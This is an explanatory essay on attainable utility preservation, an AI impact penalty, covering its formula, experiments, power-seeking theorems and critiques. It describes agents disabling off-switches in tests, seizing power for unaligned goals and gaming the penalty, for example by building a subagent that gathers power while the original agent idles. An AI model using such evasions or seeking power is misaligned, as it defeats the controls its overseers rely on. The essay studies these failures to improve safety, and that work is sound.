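Turner introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Towards a New Impact Measure* in 2018, a year before he wrote the parable to motivate it. He considered measuring impact by what humanity could attain, but decided that this would be complicated and found that using the AI system's own attainable utilities as a proxy produced better behaviour. This substitution needs defending, because what an AI system can attain has no obvious connection to what anyone else can attain.

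### From human values to the machine's power

In a comment to TurnTrout, a reader called riceissa objected that if impact means a change in people's ability to get what they want, an AI system can't measure it without knowing in detail what people want and how they see the world. Without that knowledge, the system would either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes. If researchers did manage to teach it human values, riceissa could not see what the theory would add.

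Turner replied that the theory only described why people find things impactful, and that if inferring effects on human values was so hard, perhaps designers shouldn't try. He asked what reason AI systems with goals would have to harm people catastrophically, and then, "Would they be incentivized to catastrophically impact Pebblehoarders?" His later argument implies that they would. An AI system with the goal of making paperclips gives no weight to pebbles or human welfare. Whatever the inhabitants of either planet value, the system could use the planet's metal and energy, and the inhabitants might get in its way.

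In his later argument, Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants, and an objective catastrophe if it does this to many different agents. He thought most human catastrophes were objective. Human values are complicated, and a small error in a formal description of them could ruin the result, but people's ability to pursue those values is less fragile. Given energy, time and competence, they can build a better future after a loss. He argued that even a trauma that left humans unable to get what they want, but did not affect trout or machines, would be a general loss of power, because the victims could no longer reliably make red cubes or look at blue things either.

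This part of the argument fits Pebblehoarders badly. Losing every pebble destroys what they value but leaves most of their other abilities intact. The argument works better for humans because they have many separate sources of value.

Turner then explained why an AI system might cause an objective catastrophe. In his drawings, a settler builds on good land, and a rival seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The rival can now do more with the land and the settler can do less. A robot that makes paperclips and a robot that makes staples fight for a similar reason, without hating each other. Turner summed this up in the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which is that if an AI system's goal is unaligned (different from what people want), the best way to achieve it will tend to cause a catastrophe, because gaining power helps achieve the goal.

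The conjecture allows exceptions. An AI system that valued human suffering would do harm for its own sake, and one that mismanaged a power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. A goal best served by doing nothing would be unaligned but harmless. Turner also left out the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems. He claimed that when a catastrophe is the best way to achieve a goal, it is usually because the catastrophe brings power.

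If he is right, a designer can leave human values out of the safeguard, because an AI system that gains nothing from acquiring power has lost its main reason to hurt people, whatever they care about. Turner hoped that such a system, told to make paperclips, would make its production a little more efficient instead of building lots of factories, copying itself or sitting idle.

### The penalty

AUP changes the reward that an agent receives for taking action a in state s:

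R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ / Q*_aux(s,∅)) · |Q*_aux(s,a) − Q*_aux(s,∅)|

R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task. An auxiliary goal is one that nobody asks the agent to pursue, and Q*_aux(s,a) is how well the agent could achieve it by taking action a and then pursuing it as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, so Q*_aux(s,∅) is how well the agent could achieve the goal if it waited a step first. The vertical bars give the size of the difference without its sign. Dividing by Q*_aux(s,∅) expresses the difference as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after waiting, so it doesn't matter whether the designer scores the goal out of 10 or 1,000. The designer chooses λ, and a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. If there are several auxiliary goals, the designer averages their penalties.

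The penalty covers gains in capability as well as losses, because the rival became more capable by seizing the settlement. A penalty for losses alone would not count against an agent that took land or disabled its off-switch.

Suppose an AI system could cause each of the four events from the earlier example, and that its attainable utilities for pebbles, human welfare and red cubes all start at 8.

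| Action | Change in the average | Average absolute change | Penalty after scaling, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn all pebbles into obsidian | −2.67 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Bring an asteroid down on itself | −8 | 8 | 1 |
| Acquire money | +1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Spend it on a pebble quarry | 0 | 1.33 | 0.15 |

Buying the quarry incurs a penalty even though it leaves the average unchanged, because a gain on one goal doesn't cancel losses on the others. The average absolute change is never smaller than the change in the average, so a large change in power, measured with the auxiliary goals, always brings a large penalty.

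### Would AUP save the pebbles?

Turner's experiments contain no Pebblehoarders, so how AUP would affect them must be inferred from the formula. If hoarding pebbles is one of 100 auxiliary goals and the only one affected, the average absolute change is 0.08, and the penalty after scaling is 0.01 times λ. An AI system that could do its job slightly faster by ruining every pebble would probably ruin them. If the designer left out the pebble goal, there would be no penalty.

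AUP would still give the Pebblehoarders some protection. A paperclip maker that conquered Pebblia for its metal would gain a lot of power, and a large enough penalty for that gain would make the conquest pointless. AUP removes this motive for harming Pebblehoarders, but it may not stop an agent that is merely careless.

Distance is another problem. An agent on Earth that could never reach Pebblia would have no use for the pebbles there, so their loss would hardly change its attainable utilities. It might not even register an asteroid strike on Pebblia. Turner expected AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent.

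### Early experiments

The example with 100 goals assumes that an agent can lose one ability and keep all the others. Early tests of AUP suggest that abilities are often more closely connected than that.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested the method on five small grid levels. Each level had a different possible side effect: the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Each auxiliary goal gave every state of the level a random value between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or people. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five levels, while the full version of AUP avoided it in all five. The researchers normally used 30 auxiliary goals, but five were enough in the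 crate level. Matthew Barnett cited this work in a reply to riceissa, arguing that slightly wrong auxiliary goals should be much less dangerous than a slightly wrong main goal.

The researchers also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When the agent compared its abilities with those it had at the start, it blocked the pallet to keep things as they were. When it compared them with what they would have been if it had never acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. An agent penalized only for losing abilities disabled its off-switch. A version that looked just one step ahead did the same, because an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next.

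These results support the design choices more strongly than they support attainable utility itself. Relative reachability, a rival impact measure, failed two of the five levels, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with the same design choices.

In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to a much larger test environment, SafeLife, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but the reward does not depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. The researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.

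On the task that the researchers used to tune their settings, AUP caused 27.8% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. On a task where cells appeared at random, it caused 39% of that agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. On a task with more green patterns, it caused 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. On a task that involved removing red patterns, it cut side effects by only a quarter. A crude penalty for every changed cell did better on that task, but it usually left the agent with no reward when cells appeared at random.

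The green patterns are a reasonable stand-in for pebbles because the reward gave the agent no reason to keep them. Turner and colleagues suspected that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to achieve, so the damage can show up in even one arbitrary goal. This is encouraging, but pebbles in the parable are useless for almost everything else, and the network that produced the auxiliary goal received the green cells as input. The researchers were also surprised that adding auxiliary goals lowered the agent's average reward, from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight.

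### Ways around the penalty

A more capable agent might find a way to gain power without being penalized. Turner considered using survival as the only auxiliary goal, since resources and freedom from interference help an agent stay switched on. But the agent could build a machine that detects when the agent is pursuing survival and limits its chance of surviving to what it was originally. Its measured ability to survive would then stay the same no matter how much power it gained for its real task.

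Turner's solution was to penalise the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own main goal. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, described a way around this too. The agent builds a second agent to pursue the task, and programs it so that finishing on time is worth no more than finishing a step late. Building the second agent then looks no different from waiting, so it incurs almost no penalty. Once the second agent is running, the first can do nothing forever, which is never penalised, while the second gathers power. Armstrong thought the underlying problem was that an agent could change what the penalty measures by restricting its own future actions. Turner mostly agreed, but thought a better design might fix it.

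A commenter on the sequence raised a different problem. On Turner's account, an event affects an agent only if it changes what the agent expects to attain. In a world without chance, a perfect planner is never surprised, so its expectations for its own goal don't change as it carries out its plan. It could take over the world without having an impact on itself. Turner answered that he meant power in the intuitive sense, as the opportunities a roughly human-level mind could notice and use. The commenter replied that "be nice" would also be a solution if intuitive meanings were enough, but granted that there was more hope of defining power without mentioning humans.

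The formula still penalizes a perfect planner because it compares acting with waiting, but it is less clear whether that penalty tracks power. The commenter thought separate auxiliary goals were a good proxy for power, although a clever agent could game them. Turner's fix for this was to use the main goal instead, which the commenter thought lost most of the connection with power.

The penalty would block useful power as well as dangerous power, even if no agent could game it. Turner accepted that an AUP agent could not secure the future on its own, for example by stopping other people from building dangerous AI systems. He hoped that it could do more limited jobs, and that people could switch it off if they disliked its actions.

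### Turner's confidence and later doubts

At the end of the sequence in 2020, Turner gave a 70% probability that the catastrophic convergence conjecture was true, and 85% that the idea behind AUP would prevent catastrophe if it was, which implies about a 60% chance that both hold. He gave 65% to some version of AUP solving side effects in a very wide range of real-world tasks for systems less capable than humans. He was much less confident that there is a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe, giving it 25%.

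Turner said on AXRP in 2021 that the approach did not address inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to adopt the goal its designers intended. He had also come to believe that maximising an objective was the wrong way to think about building a safe and powerful AI system.

Turner later added a note to the AUP posts saying that they wrongly treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He now thinks of reward as a signal that shapes a system's behaviour during training, and says the trained system need not have reward as its goal. However, a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward.

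If Turner's later view is right, subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't necessarily make a system want to avoid power. This doesn't undermine the SafeLife results, which are measurements of what trained agents did. But it weakens the argument about very capable agents, because that argument depends on the agents wanting exactly what the formula rewards.

### Do most goals lead to seeking power?

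Turner's case for AUP also depends on how strongly AI systems would tend to seek power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, he and his colleagues proved that in certain simple worlds, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argued that this result falls well short of showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because other people's welfare matters too.

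Thorstad's main counterexample replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If an agent there does nothing but count sheep, it is hard to believe that a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland very differently from being shut down. But Dreamland contains many options, so the reasoning behind the theorems implies that most agents should enter it. Thorstad concluded that we can learn little about how real agents would treat shutdown by counting options.

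A related objection is that the theorems count every rearrangement of an agent's values, however unlikely. Thorstad would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her, and could not easily have had the opposite preference. A well-trained AI system might be just as unlikely to end up with values that make shutdown unattractive.

These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but they are less reassuring about systems whose training has gone wrong, which AUP is meant to restrain. Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong badly enough, and reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. This refusal is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do when pursuing a goal of its own.

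Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responded to earlier criticism from Thorstad and others by partly defending the prediction that agents will pursue power. Power is useful for most goals, but it is often impossible to say which of an agent's options offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction is more informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is also when a catastrophe seems most likely.

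Researchers have begun to look for this tendency in trained models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats it as appearing only under some conditions, and tests for it in the language model OLMo-3 using six kinds of task. Designers could learn more about whether they need AUP from tests like these than from further theorems about randomly chosen goals.

### Where the method stands

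In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) reported tests of AUP in small gridworlds and in environments based on the Game of Life. These results are a long way from showing that AUP could restrain a highly capable AI system, but other researchers have reused parts of the method. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts AUP's comparison with doing nothing at each step but penalises only harmful effects.

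*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. The more an action's scores differ from those of a cautious default action, the larger the penalty. The system raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a level the user chooses. The method therefore doesn't require calculating attainable utilities or guessing a good value for λ. In tests on coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. But the system has to observe harm in order to adjust, so it offers less protection against an irreversible first mistake.

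Other researchers want to protect people's abilities directly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP protects the agent's own options, and instead limits harm to the recipient of the agent's care. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) make human power the AI system's whole objective, building on the approach in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). Their system estimates how well each person could achieve many possible goals, without trying to work out what people want, and gives extra weight to people with little power. So far Heitzig and Potham have analysed it mainly in simplified situations, and have left large-scale testing to a companion paper.

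Even this approach would do little for XYZ. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, someone who can choose any one of k goals and be certain of achieving it has log₂ k bits of power. A Pebblehoarder with 100 such goals would have 6.64 bits, and losing the pebble goal would reduce that by less than 0.02 bits. The measure treats all possible goals alike so that the AI system doesn't have to guess which ones people hold, so it can't reflect that XYZ cared only about pebbles.
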